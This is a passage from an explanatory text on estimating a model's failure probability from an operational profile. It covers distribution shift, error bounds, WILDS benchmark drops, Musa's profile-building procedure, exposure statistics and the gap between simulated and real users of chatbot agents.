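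An assessor needs evidence from outside the collection to detect a mismatch. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) warns that without such evidence, a system may fail unexpectedly in operation on inputs that testing did not include.

### Changes after release

A dataset that matched the live inputs at release can stop matching later. Seasonal changes are the easiest to foresee. If the road-sign developers collect images for a full year, the mix may be right for the year as a whole, but the share of snowy images will still be far too low for January.

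Changes in how people use a product are less predictable. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of ChatGPT's consumer traffic in June 2024 to 73% a year later, while total daily messages grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion. The share rose mainly because existing groups of users, including the earliest, changed how they used ChatGPT, so its operational profile would have changed even if OpenAI had stopped accepting new accounts in June 2024.

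More recent figures also show people changing their habits. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up, and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first 28 days. The second figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it counts every task a person has ever tried and so can never fall. The first suggests that a sample of new users' messages would poorly predict what the same people will send later.

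Sometimes the developer causes the change in inputs. Requests to create or analyse images and other media made up 2% of ChatGPT use in July 2024 and just over 7% a year later. They spiked in April 2025 after OpenAI released better image generation. Logs from before that release could not have shown how many people would want to use it.

Performative prediction is the general name for cases in which a model's predictions, once people act on them, change the distribution that the model has to predict. For a reliability estimate, this means that the region weights depend on the model. Let $\theta$ stand for the parameters of the model in use. Its failure probability is

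$$\lambda(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i(\theta)\, f_i(\theta)$$

An assessor with logs from an older model, $\theta_0$, knows only $w_i(\theta_0)$. For example, with invented numbers, 10% of users' requests to a chatbot are for translations, and it gets 20% of those wrong. A new model gets only 2% wrong. With the old weights, the assessor expects translation to contribute 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the failure probability. But once users notice the improvement, translations rise to 30% of their requests, and the contribution is 0.006. This is much better than the old model's 0.02, but three times the forecast. Users' reactions can also lower the failure probability, for instance if drivers learn that a sign reader is unreliable in snow and switch it off.

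Developers can collect new logs and retrain, but the retrained model may change the inputs again. If each round moves a region's weight half as far as the last, starting with 8 percentage points, the total movement can never exceed 16 points and the profile settles. If the movements don't shrink, the profile may never settle. A model is "performatively stable" when it is the best choice for the inputs that its own use produces. Another model could still have a lower failure probability if its use produced easier inputs.

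The ChatGPT data is consistent with some effect of this kind. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the growth in messages per user partly to better models and partly to people slowly discovering what the existing ones could do. Only the growth from better models is performative, because users who discover old features would have changed the profile even without better models.

### Language models

The assumption that training data resembles live inputs is especially weak for language models, because neither of their two main kinds of training data is a sample of user requests. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In post-training, it learns to give good responses, both from example queries with ideal answers and from its own attempts, which another program grades.

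Pretraining text consists largely of documents that people wrote for other people. A web page about refunds may share a topic with a request to make an email to a shop sound less angry, but the model has to do different things with them. Chatterji and colleagues found that about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were to edit, summarise, translate or otherwise change text the user had supplied. Few web pages contain a text along with a request to change it. Even an exact count of topics in the pretraining text would therefore be a poor basis for weighting the inputs a deployed model will receive.

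Post-training data looks more like live use, but developers choose it for what it teaches. Chang and colleagues had about 344,000 procedures for training, all of them how-to instructions, whereas how-to advice makes up about 8.5% of ChatGPT messages. Training on the procedures raised the scores of three models by more than 10 points on the how-to test. A developer who combines many such datasets is likely to include more examples of a skill than its share of live use would justify if the model lacks that skill or good examples are easy to get.

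Public chat logs are closer to live use because real people wrote most of the messages, but they can still differ a lot from a particular product's traffic. Ma and colleagues compared the Australian part of WildChat, which runs from April 2023 to July 2025, with global figures from OpenAI Signals, the company's published usage statistics. Both datasets used the same categories.

| Share of use | Global ChatGPT | Australian WildChat |
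|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 37.3% | 61.1% |
| Asks the model to produce something | 39.8% | 74.8% |
| Asks for information or advice | 42.1% | 13.9% |
| Writing | 28.1% | 33.2% |
| Practical guidance | 28.8% | 14.7% |
| Self-expression | 7.5% | 16.7% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect a local pattern of use, but warn that the samples are not strictly comparable. Their other results suggest that WildChat itself accounts for at least part of the differences. They classified 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four more countries and found work shares of 83.8% for China, 53.0% for Canada, 51.0% for the United States and 40.9% for the United Kingdom, all above the global figure for ChatGPT. Some of the gap could come from when the conversations took place, since work's share of ChatGPT messages was 47% in June 2024. The users probably differ too. *AI Fiction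 in the Wild* (2026) notes that WildChat's chatbots were free and required no account, and that heavy users account for a larger share of WildChat than of a random sample of logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

Trends in public logs need the same caution. Self-expression, which includes greetings, role play and personal reflection, was generally below 10% of the Australian conversations through most of 2023 and 2024, then reached 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues interpret the rise as people turning to chatbots for more personal purposes. But it falls in the period that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* excluded because of automated prompts, so programs may account for some of it. A separate study with the same title as Chatterji's, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It found a more modest increase, with expressive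 conversations growing to a fifth or more of use over three years. The trend is probably real, but the 60% figure is too unreliable to use as a weight.

LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection, comes from a research demonstration where users pick a model from a list. *RAW* (2026) points out that the published data has no timestamps or user identifiers, so researchers cannot check whether its topics changed over time or whether a few people wrote a large part of it.

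Figures from the right product can also be out of date or cover only part of its use. The following shares come from Chatterji and colleagues.

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |

An assessor who used the 2024 shares for the chat product in 2025 would have given technical help more than twice its proper weight. Chatterji and colleagues suspect that programmers had moved to other tools, which send requests to the models directly or let the models write code on their own. If so, technical requests were still reaching the models, and an estimate for all uses of a model would need to include them. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the figures to September 2026, leaves out business accounts and the programming agent Codex. OpenAI says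 the data therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use.

Conversations with one company's chatbot may not resemble those with another's either. Chatterji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that 33% of work-related conversations with its model Claude were about programming. Technical help of every kind made up just over 10% of work-related ChatGPT messages in July 2025. The two studies selected and classified conversations differently, but Chatterji and colleagues think part of the gap comes from differences between the chatbots' users. Recent logs from a developer's own product are a better source, if the developer has them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that OpenAI's recent production data gave more accurate predictions than WildChat.

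## How wrong does the estimate become when live inputs differ?

The error depends on how much probability moves between regions of the input space and how much their failure rates differ. The estimate stays correct if inputs move only between regions with the same failure rate, but if even a few move into a region where the model often fails, the failure probability can become several times higher.

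### When only the weights change

Let $w_i$ be region $i$'s share of the training data and $w_i'$ its weight among live inputs. Suppose for now that the failure rate $f_i$ in each region stays the same. Subtracting the estimated failure probability from the live one gives

$$\lambda_{\text{live}} - \lambda_{\text{train}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (w_i' - w_i)\, f_i$$

Both sets of weights add up to 1, so whatever some regions gain, others lose. The total amount gained is the total variation distance between the two sets:

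$$\delta = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i' - w_i|$$

The error is largest when all of this probability leaves the region with the lowest failure rate, $f_{\min}$, and goes to the region with the highest, $f_{\max}$, or the reverse. Therefore

$$|\lambda_{\text{live}} - \lambda_{\text{train}}| \le \delta\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min})$$

Suppose the cars with the road-sign classifier go to a fleet in a snowier place than the one where the developers collected their images.

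| Region | Training weight | Live weight | Failure rate | Change in failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.001 | −0.00010 |
| Rain | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.005 | +0.00005 |
| Snow | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.2 | +0.01800 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | +0.01795 |

The failure probability rises more than fivefold, from 0.00415 to 0.0221 (from one misread sign in 241 to one in 45), although only a tenth of the probability has moved between weather conditions. The bound allows a change of at most 0.10 × 0.199 = 0.0199. The actual change is close to this because nine-tenths of the probability that moved went from clear weather to snow. If all of it had gone from clear weather to rain, the failure probability would have risen by only 0.0004.

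Under this bound, the developers can guarantee that the estimate is within 0.001 of the truth only if the weights are accurate to within a total variation distance of 0.005. They don't know this distance before release, but they can calculate the worst result over a set of profiles they consider possible.

### Why the estimate tends to be too low

The error can go in either direction, and one more rearrangement shows which. Let $r_i = w_i'/w_i$ be a region's importance weight, its live probability divided by its share of the training data. The average of $r_i$ under the training weights is 1, so, if every live region appears in the training data,

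$$\lambda_{\text{live}} - \lambda_{\text{train}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,(r_i - 1)\, f_i = \operatorname{Cov}_w(r, f)$$

The error is the covariance between the importance weights and the failure rates. The estimate is too low when the model tends to fail more on inputs that are more common in deployment than in training. In the example, snow has the highest failure rate and an importance weight of 10, meaning it is ten times as common in deployment as in training.

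If a kind of input is rare in the training data, its share of live inputs can rise much more than it can fall. Snow that makes up 1% of the training data could become a hundred times as common, but its share can drop by only one percentage point. If models fail most on inputs that are rare in the training data, a large shift will therefore usually make the estimate too optimistic.

For any model that does well on common inputs, the estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. With the road-sign failure rates, the live failure probability could be anywhere from 0.001, if the weather is always clear, to 0.2, if it always snows. The estimate of 0.00415 can therefore be too high by at most 0.00315 but too low by as much as 0.196. If a fleet never drives in snow, its failure probability would be about 0.0022, so the estimate would be nearly twice the true value, but the absolute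 error would be only about 0.002.

A model is likely to fail more often where training data are sparse, because it has fewer examples to learn from and because ordinary training minimises average error, to which rare inputs contribute little. Some of the best evidence comes from *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift. On one task, detecting toxic comments on news articles, a standard model was 92.2% accurate on average but only 56.0% accurate on the worst group of comments, which mentioned a demographic group that was a minority in the training data. A training method that concentrates on the worst-performing group raised its accuracy to 70.0% without any new data, so the small share of such comments in ordinary training probably caused some of the failures.

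Zhao and colleagues found mixed results. On MNIST, weighting by density lowered the failure rate, which suggests that failures are rarer where data are dense, but the tests covered only the densest regions. The Siemens errors clustered in the densest area, along the boundary between the classes, where points are hard to classify however many examples there are.

Koh and colleagues found another exception in records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Black and Hispanic people made up more than 90% of the stops, yet the model did worst on them. At a threshold where it found 60% of all the weapons, 36.2% of the white pedestrians it flagged had one, compared with 18.3% of the Hispanic and 13.5% of the Black pedestrians. A model trained only on Black pedestrians did no better for that group, at 13.1%, so a shortage of relevant data did not explain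 the gap. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. These percentages also fall when few of the people stopped have weapons, and Black people who were stopped were one-fifth as likely as white people to have one.

Sparse training data is one of several causes of failure. When live inputs differ greatly from the training data, assessors should expect the estimate to understate the failure rate. They still need to measure the rate in each region of the input space, because rare inputs can be easy.

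Koh and colleagues trained a model on BDD100K driving images, about half of them taken in daylight, to identify which of nine kinds of object appeared in each image. Its accuracy was 87.1% on a similar mixture and 89.7% on images taken outside daylight hours. If a fleet drove only outside daylight hours, an estimate based on the training mixture would give an error rate of 12.9% instead of 10.3%, which is about a quarter too high.

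Other researchers had found the opposite for drawing boxes around objects in BDD100K, with worse results outside daylight hours. Koh and colleagues think the task explains the difference, because tail lights can show that a car is present but not where its edges are. The same change in weights can therefore make an estimate pessimistic for one task and optimistic for another.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

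So far, the failure rates have stayed fixed. If they change from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, the error has a second part:

$$\lambda_{\text{live}} - \lambda_{\text{train}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} (w_i' - w_i)\, f_i + \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i'\,(f_i' - f_i)$$

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs while the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. More snow on the road is an example. Covariate shift changes the region weights. It can also change the failure rate of a broad region by altering the mix of inputs inside it, such as the proportion of blizzards among snowy images.

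Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the inputs with a given label look the same as before. If a new fleet passes stop signs twice as often, in the same weather and from the same angles, every region that contains only stop signs doubles in weight but keeps the same failure rate.

When the mix of labels changes, so does the failure rate on inputs that look alike but have different labels. Suppose a classifier of tissue images labels every blurry image "healthy", and one blurry image in ten shows a tumour, so its failure rate on blurry images is 10%. If the odds of a tumour triple across all images, that failure rate rises to 25%.

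Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same input. A sign reader from Britain reads a sign marked 50 as 50 miles per hour, but a nearly identical sign in France means 50 kilometres per hour. Even if the signs arrived in exactly the expected proportions, so that all the weights were right, the reader would still be wrong about almost every speed limit. Koh and colleagues mention a medical version, in which a hospital changes its procedures or the definition of a label. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) adds that spammers and fraudsters may cause such shifts on purpose to avoid detection.

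Another kind of change, correlation shift, is easy to miss when regions are broad. It happens when a misleading association in the training data weakens or reverses. If nearly all the training images of ice warnings have snow in the background, the classifier may learn to use the snow as a clue. Ice warnings in clear weather would then raise the failure rate in the clear region, even if the share of clear weather stayed at 70%.

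Real shifts often combine several of these changes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a measured drop in performance among them. In the paper's example, a model trained on data from West Virginia predicts from demographic information whether a person has a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland.

The method compares the two states through a shared distribution, which gives most weight to kinds of people who are common in both. If $p(x)$ is the density of training inputs and $q(x)$ the density of live inputs, the shared density is

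$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

The calculation moves from West Virginia to Maryland in three steps and measures how much the error changes at each. The first step replaces the West Virginia population with the shared one, which raises the error if Maryland has more of the people for whom the model already predicted poorly. The second keeps the shared population but replaces West Virginia's employment outcomes with Maryland's, which measures concept shift. The third replaces the shared population with Maryland's, which raises the error if the model does badly on people who were rare or absent in the training data.

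For the road signs, the formula gives shared weights of about 0.674 for clear weather, 0.307 for rain and 0.019 for snow, with a failure probability of 0.0060. Moving from the training weights to the shared weights adds 0.0019 to the failure probability, and moving from there to the live weights adds 0.0161. About 90% of the error therefore comes from the last step, where rare inputs matter most. When the last step dominates, Cai and colleagues recommend collecting more examples of those inputs. When the first step dominates, retraining on the existing examples with different weights may be enough. They warn that the division between the first and last steps can be somewhat arbitrary. Their method also needs some labelled inputs from the new setting.

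### Inputs outside the training data

A region with no training examples has a share of zero, so it adds nothing to the estimate, even if the model fails on every input there. *Rethinking GA2Ms* uses the name diversity shift for test inputs from a part of the input space that was absent from training. Let $u$ be the probability that a live input falls in such a part, $f_u$ the model's failure rate there, and $\lambda_{\text{seen}}$ its failure probability on all other live inputs. Then

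$$\lambda_{\text{live}} = (1 - u)\,\lambda_{\text{seen}} + u f_u$$

The training data provide no direct evidence about either $u$ or $f_u$. Suppose 2% of live signs are in thick fog, which none of the training images show, and the other 98% follow the live weights in the table. The known kinds of weather contribute 0.98 × 0.0221, or about 0.0217. Fog adds between 0 and 0.02, so the total lies between 0.0217 and 0.0417. The developers cannot narrow this range by reweighting their images, because they have no images of fog.

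The classifier's confidence is also an unreliable guide to when it is wrong. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, reports that models often give very confident wrong answers when inputs don't follow the training distribution. A monitor that flagged only low-confidence answers would miss those failures.

### More data narrows the interval around the wrong value

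An assessor may hope to fix the estimate by collecting more data. If the new data come from the same source, this reduces the sampling error but leaves the mismatch as it was. Suppose the road-sign developers test their classifier on larger and larger sets in the training proportions, and the measured error rate is always 0.00415. The standard error for $N$ images is $\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)/N}$, which gives these 95% confidence intervals:

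| Test images | 95% confidence interval | Distance from the live value of 0.0221 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0013 to 0.0070 | 12 standard errors |
| 20,000 | 0.0033 to 0.0050 | 39 standard errors |
| 2,000,000 | 0.0041 to 0.0042 | 395 standard errors |

None of the intervals contains the true value, and the largest test set gives the most misleading one. The expected squared error of the estimate is

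$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{train}}(1-\lambda_{\text{train}})}{N} + (\lambda_{\text{live}} - \lambda_{\text{train}})^2$$

Adding more images shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. At 2,000 images, the second term is already about 150 times the first.

In the reliability model of Zhao and colleagues, the upper bound also approaches the estimate as the numbers of data points and tested points grow, whether or not the training data resemble the live inputs. At a fixed bandwidth, the variance of the estimated density is roughly inversely proportional to the number of data points, and the variance of each region's failure rate falls as assessors test more points there.

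Extra data from the old source still helps measure failure rates. The set of 20,000 images has 200 in snow, and the set of 2,000,000 has 20,000. If the developers later learn that snow makes up a tenth of live inputs, they can multiply that fraction by a precise failure rate for snow. A larger training set may also improve the classifier. But if it halves the failure rate in every region, the estimate and the live failure probability both halve, so the estimate is still too low by the same factor.

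### Drops measured on benchmarks

*WILDS* remains a useful starting point for judging how large these errors can be. Models performed worse after a shift on all ten of its datasets. The following table shows five of them.

| Task | What changed | Measure | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumour tissue | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Complete program code | Code repository | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4% | 67.9% |
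| Identify wild animals | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Identify the genetic treatment of cells | Experimental batch | Accuracy | 39.8% | 29.9% |
| Find heads of wheat | Country | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |

Macro F1 is a score out of 100 that counts rare species as much as common ones. The tumour classifier's error rate more than quadrupled, from 6.8% to 29.7%, while the code model's rose by a factor of about 1.3, from 24.6% to 32.1%. Neither tumour figure would directly predict the error rate in a hospital, because Koh and colleagues balanced the images so that half showed tumours.

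The drops are also larger than a typical shift would cause, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell substantially. They left out several real shifts that made little difference. For example, a model trained on BDD100K images from New York was 87.9% accurate there and 86.9% accurate in California. Many of the shifts they tried on Amazon and Yelp reviews also caused only modest drops.

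The figures without shift come from two kinds of comparison. For tumours, code and animals, Koh and colleagues tested the same model on new data from its training sources. For cells and wheat, they trained another model on a mixture that included the new batches or countries, and tested both models on the same new data. They prefer the second comparison because some places are harder than others. For instance, wheat heads in a dense field are difficult to tell apart even for a model that has seen many such fields.

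If an assessor forecasts live performance from data like the training data, the forecast is wrong by the full drop in performance on live inputs, whether those inputs are unfamiliar or just hard. In a genetics experiment that Koh and colleagues left out of their benchmark, a model had to predict where a protein called MAX binds to DNA. Its average precision was 68.3% on the kinds of cell in its training data but 45.0% on liver cells, so the forecast would have been 23.3 points too high. A model trained on liver cells reached only 57.6% on them, which means that training on the right cells could have recovered 12.6 of those points.

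More recent experiments still find large drops. *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) kept the test set fixed and changed the training data. It measured the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On a dataset about adults' incomes, a model trained on matching data scored 0.809, and one trained on shifted data scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. On a dataset about strokes, the scores were 0.842 and 0.608. The researchers created the shifts deliberately, so the results show what a bad mismatch can do but give little evidence of how often one that severe occurs.

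Newer image models have narrowed some gaps but not closed them. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) further trained CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, on the wild animal task and a satellite image task from *WILDS*. Performance improved substantially, but one method that did well on familiar data brought smaller gains on shifted data. *WildIng* (2026) tested adapters, which are small modules added to a large model and trained for a particular task, and found that they made wildlife recognition worse outside the training region. A model's score after such training can therefore be an especially poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

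People may not notice the shifts that cause these drops. *Control+Shift* (2024) generated image datasets with increasing shift and tested several common networks on them. Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew, even when the differences were almost invisible. An assessor could therefore look through a sample of live images, find them similar to the training images, and still have a badly wrong estimate.

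Correct weights would not prevent every such error either. In the satellite task, models identify how land or buildings are used, and the training data has far fewer images of Africa than of the Americas. Koh and colleagues found that the gap in accuracy between regions appeared only when they also tested on images from later years. On those images, one model was 55.3% accurate for the Americas and 32.8% for Africa. An assessor who had only images from the training years would have found similar failure rates in both regions and expected a higher share of African images to make little difference.

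## How can live inputs be predicted before anyone uses the system?

Before a new system has live inputs to count, its developers usually know something about who will buy it, where those customers will use it and how people use similar products. They can use this knowledge to set region weights without assuming that the training data has the right proportions.

### Musa's procedure

Musa's 1993 procedure divides customers' use of a system into smaller and smaller parts. Heiko Koziolek explains its five steps in a chapter of *Dependability Engineering*, edited by Hasselbring and Giesecke (2005). First, developers group the customers, the people or organisations that buy the system, by how they will use it. Second, they divide each customer group into user groups, such as administrators and regular users. Third, they identify system modes, which are sets of functions that belong together, such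 as those for normal and for overloaded traffic. Fourth, they list the functions within each mode, meaning the tasks in the design. There are typically 50 to 300 functions. Finally, they match the functions to operations, the tasks as programmers implemented them. One function can become several operations, as when changing an article in an online shop means deleting the old one and adding a new one.

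The developers multiply the probabilities at each step. In Koziolek's example, small companies have a probability of 70% and regular users make up 90% of each customer group. The table shows one branch for a telephone system, with invented shares for the last three steps.

| Step | Part of the system's use | Share of the part above | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Small companies | 0.70 | 0.70 |
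| Users | Regular users | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| System modes | Normal traffic | 0.95 | 0.599 |
| Functions | Forward a call | 0.60 | 0.359 |
| Operations | Forward a voice call | 0.70 | 0.251 |

Large companies forward voice calls too, so the developers repeat the calculation for every other branch and add up the results.

The figures have to be shares of use rather than of customers. If 70 of 100 customers are small companies and the other 30 are large companies that each make ten times as many calls, small companies account for only 70 of every 370 calls, or 19%.

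Developers can save work by estimating probabilities for each variable separately instead of for every combination, but this is valid only if the variables are independent. Suppose the road-sign team expects 10% of signs to appear in snow and 40% after dark. Multiplying gives 4% for snow after dark. But if 60% of the signs in snow appear after dark because winter nights are long, the correct figure is 6%.

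### How accurate expert-built profiles are

Koziolek reports that Musa estimated a profile takes about one staff month for a project with ten developers, 100,000 lines of code and 18 months of work. Hewlett-Packard reorganised its tests of an operating system around profiles and halved testing time and cost. These savings suggest the profiles helped testers focus on parts of the system worth testing, but profiles with fairly inaccurate probabilities might have saved as much time and money.

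Direct comparisons between a predicted profile and later use are scarce. Smidts and colleagues (2014), in *Software testing with an operational profile*, surveyed the field and classified profiles by features such as their structure, the boundaries of the software they cover, and when and how developers build them. They did not test forecasts, and they identified many open questions about how to define and develop a profile. An older study, *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), describes a large industrial system whose testers followed an operational profile. The system's reliability in beta testing, a trial before general release, differed from what they expected, which the study attributes to differences in the operational profile.

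Koziolek cites a 1994 report by Musa that errors in the functions' probabilities cause errors less than a fifth as large in failure intensity, the rate of failures over time. This is plausible for a system with a hundred functions that all fail about equally often, because shifting use from one to another hardly changes the overall failure rate. It doesn't hold for the road-sign classifier, where almost half of the failures occur in snow. Raising the weight of snow by 10%, from 0.01 to 0.011, raises the failure probability by 4.8%, about half the error in the weight.

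In *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors*, Chen, Mathur and Rego generated random graphs to represent programs, introduced errors into the profile and found that the error in four reliability models grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile. The growth would be linear if reliability were a weighted sum of fixed failure rates, with the profile supplying the weights. But these models infer reliability from the failures that testers find, and a wrong profile probably also changes which failures they find.

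Koziolek also describes a objection that Whittaker and Voas raised in 2000, that profiles oversimplify the inputs that come from other software, such as the operating system. Musa's teaching material partly answers this. In *How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), developers begin by listing everything that can start an operation, including external systems and the system itself. The example product in his StickyMinds article *More reliable software faster and cheaper* has an operation that no caller would request, an audit of the phone-number database.

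Their other objection is that people often use software in ways its developers did not intend, so testers who follow the profile may neglect functions that turn out to matter. This objection is harder to answer because an expert cannot give a probability to a use nobody has thought of.

### Similar products and exposure statistics

Records from a similar product or an older release are usually a better source than opinion. Developers can count how often each kind of input occurs in the records and adjust for known differences between the two products. If the mix of users will differ, the weight of region $i$ is

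$$w_i = \sum_g \pi_g\, w_{i \mid g}$$

where $\pi_g$ is the share of the new product's inputs that the developers expect from user group $g$, and $w_{i \mid g}$ is the share of that group's inputs that fell in region $i$ in the old records. Suppose that 40% of programmers' requests to an existing chatbot contain code, compared with 5% of other people's. If programmers will send half of the requests to a new chatbot, code should have a weight of 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225.

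This calculation assumes that each group will behave the same way in both products. The assumption fails for new features, so developers have to estimate those features' share of inputs separately.

For vehicles, developers can also use exposure statistics, which measure how often a vehicle encounters a given condition. Before installing the classifier in any of the new fleet's vehicles, the road-sign developers could combine weather records for the fleet's routes with logs of those vehicles' past trips. The invented figures below cover 320 working hours that are typical of a whole year.

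| Weather | Working hours | Signs passed per hour | Signs passed | Region weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 180 | 20 | 3,600 | 0.60 |
| Rain | 90 | 20 | 1,800 | 0.30 |
| Snow | 50 | 12 | 600 | 0.10 |

The vehicles pass fewer signs per hour in snow because drivers slow down and cancel some trips. With these weights, the failure probability is 0.0221, the live value from the earlier example, compared with 0.00415 using the training shares. If the developers had used the hours alone, snow would have had a weight of 0.156 and the estimate would have been 0.0332, about 50% too high.

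Past weather predicts future weather imperfectly. Suppose that snow could account for from 5% of signs in a mild year to 15% in a harsh one, with clear weather always twice as common as rain. The failure probability then ranges from 0.012 to 0.032. Even the lower end is nearly three times the estimate from the training shares, so a rough exposure figure would still have been a large improvement.

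The regions must also be defined the same way in both sources. A weather station may record snow only when it is falling, but the developers may have labelled every image with snow on the ground as snowy. The developers must also measure failure rates separately, because exposure statistics don't include them. If they measured the failure rate of 0.2 for snow on 200 test images, sampling error in that rate alone could move the total by about 0.0055 in either direction.

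### Building an operational dataset

The reliability model of Dong and colleagues estimates a density from individual inputs, so it needs those inputs as well as overall proportions. To supply them, they propose building an "operational dataset", a collection of inputs that represents future use. The dataset can differ from the training data and needs no labels. Developers can build it by reweighting existing data, running simulations or using generative models, and an analysis of the system's operating conditions can guide this work.

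Reweighting gives every existing example an importance weight. For the snowier fleet, each snow image would count 10 times, each rain image 1.03 times and each clear image 0.86 times. Snow images, which are 1% of the dataset, would then make up 10% of the profile. If most of them came from a single storm, the density for snow would mainly describe that storm. Reweighting assumes that the developers know the right proportions and that the snow in their images looks like the snow on the new routes. It also cannot add fog to a dataset that has none.

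A simulator can generate the missing images of fog. Developers then assume that these images resemble the real camera's closely enough for the density estimate to put them in the right regions.

A generative model is a neural network that learns to produce new examples like those in its training set. If it is trained on the classifier's training data, it will tend to reproduce the same proportions. Developers can request more snow images, but their variety is limited by the few snow images the model learned from. As with a simulator, the frequency of each condition still has to come from weather records or another outside source.

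### Language models that play users

A new chatbot has no record of past user messages, so developers often have a language model play the user. They give the model a goal, such as returning an air purifier, and it writes each of the user's messages in reply to the chatbot. These simulations can suggest how people will phrase a request or react to an answer, but not how often people will make that request, because the developers choose the goals.

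In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University tested how closely simulated users resemble people. They used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline and a shop. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three people from separate groups on each task. Then they had 31 simulators play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent. The table compares people with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

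| Feature | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short turns | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite turns | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Turns that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Turns that switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

*When AI plays the customer*, an opinion article by Spurthi Tallam in the Hindustan Times, compares one participant with GPT-4o in the role of a customer returning an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the participant replied only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the return took eight turns. GPT-4o gave the same details in a full sentence and finished in three turns.

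Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was with people. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8% with simulated ones, so a developer who relied on the most favourable simulator would underestimate how often the agent fails. The agent did worse with four simulators trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions rather than to greater realism.

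*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap. The simulators missed some habits of real users and showed others that real users did not have. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) studied people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria doing τ-bench tasks and concluded that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones.

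Liang Chen's 2026 study, which Tallam also describes, examined customers' decisions as well as their style. It used 2,790 real conversations in which an AI agent tried to sell a Chinese matchmaking company's services, 793 of which led to a payment. Chen gave simulators the conversation so far and compared their next reply with the customer's. The simulators behaved much like customers who eventually bought, but were less accurate for those who did not. Chen writes that real non-buyers say "not now" and stop, while simulated ones ask about price. Among non-buyers, resistance was lower in the simulated conversations than in the real ones (13.5% against 25.1%), and deliberation was higher (40.1% against 21.9%).

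This test was easier than the real task because every simulated reply followed a real conversation. Before a first release, a simulator can only continue from its own earlier messages, so errors can accumulate. For example, if real customers have a one in four chance of leaving after each reply and simulated customers have a one in eight chance, simulated conversations will last eight turns on average instead of four, and inputs from late in a conversation will be overrepresented.

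### Weights from simulated users

Weights taken from simulated users can therefore be badly wrong even if each message looks realistic. The next table combines invented failure rates for two agents with the shares of short turns for GPT-4o and for people.

| Agent | Failure rate on short turns | Failure rate on other turns | Failure probability with simulated users | Failure probability with people |
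|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 2.08% | 4.32% |
| B | 4% | 3% | 3.01% | 3.29% |

Agent A looks better in simulation, but people would see fewer failures with agent B. Developers could reweight the simulated turns so that 29% of them are short. Reweighting would correct the estimate only if short simulated turns resembled short human ones, and it would require the human data that the simulator was supposed to replace.

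The human figures are also not an operational profile, because the participants were crowd workers playing a role, mostly English speakers in the United States. Someone trying to get their own money back might be more persistent.

Defenders of simulators mostly accept these gaps and argue for a narrower use. Zhou and colleagues consider simulators valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. They suggest comparing agents widely in simulation, then checking the ranking by having people complete a smaller set of tasks. This is sensible, and the example of agents A and B shows why the second step is necessary. But a developer can't work out from a correct ranking how often the better agent will fail.

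Another reply is that simulators can improve. Zhou and colleagues cite 2025 work by Dou and colleagues, whose simulators agreed better with human evaluations when given user profiles. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* began to narrow the gap by combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour.

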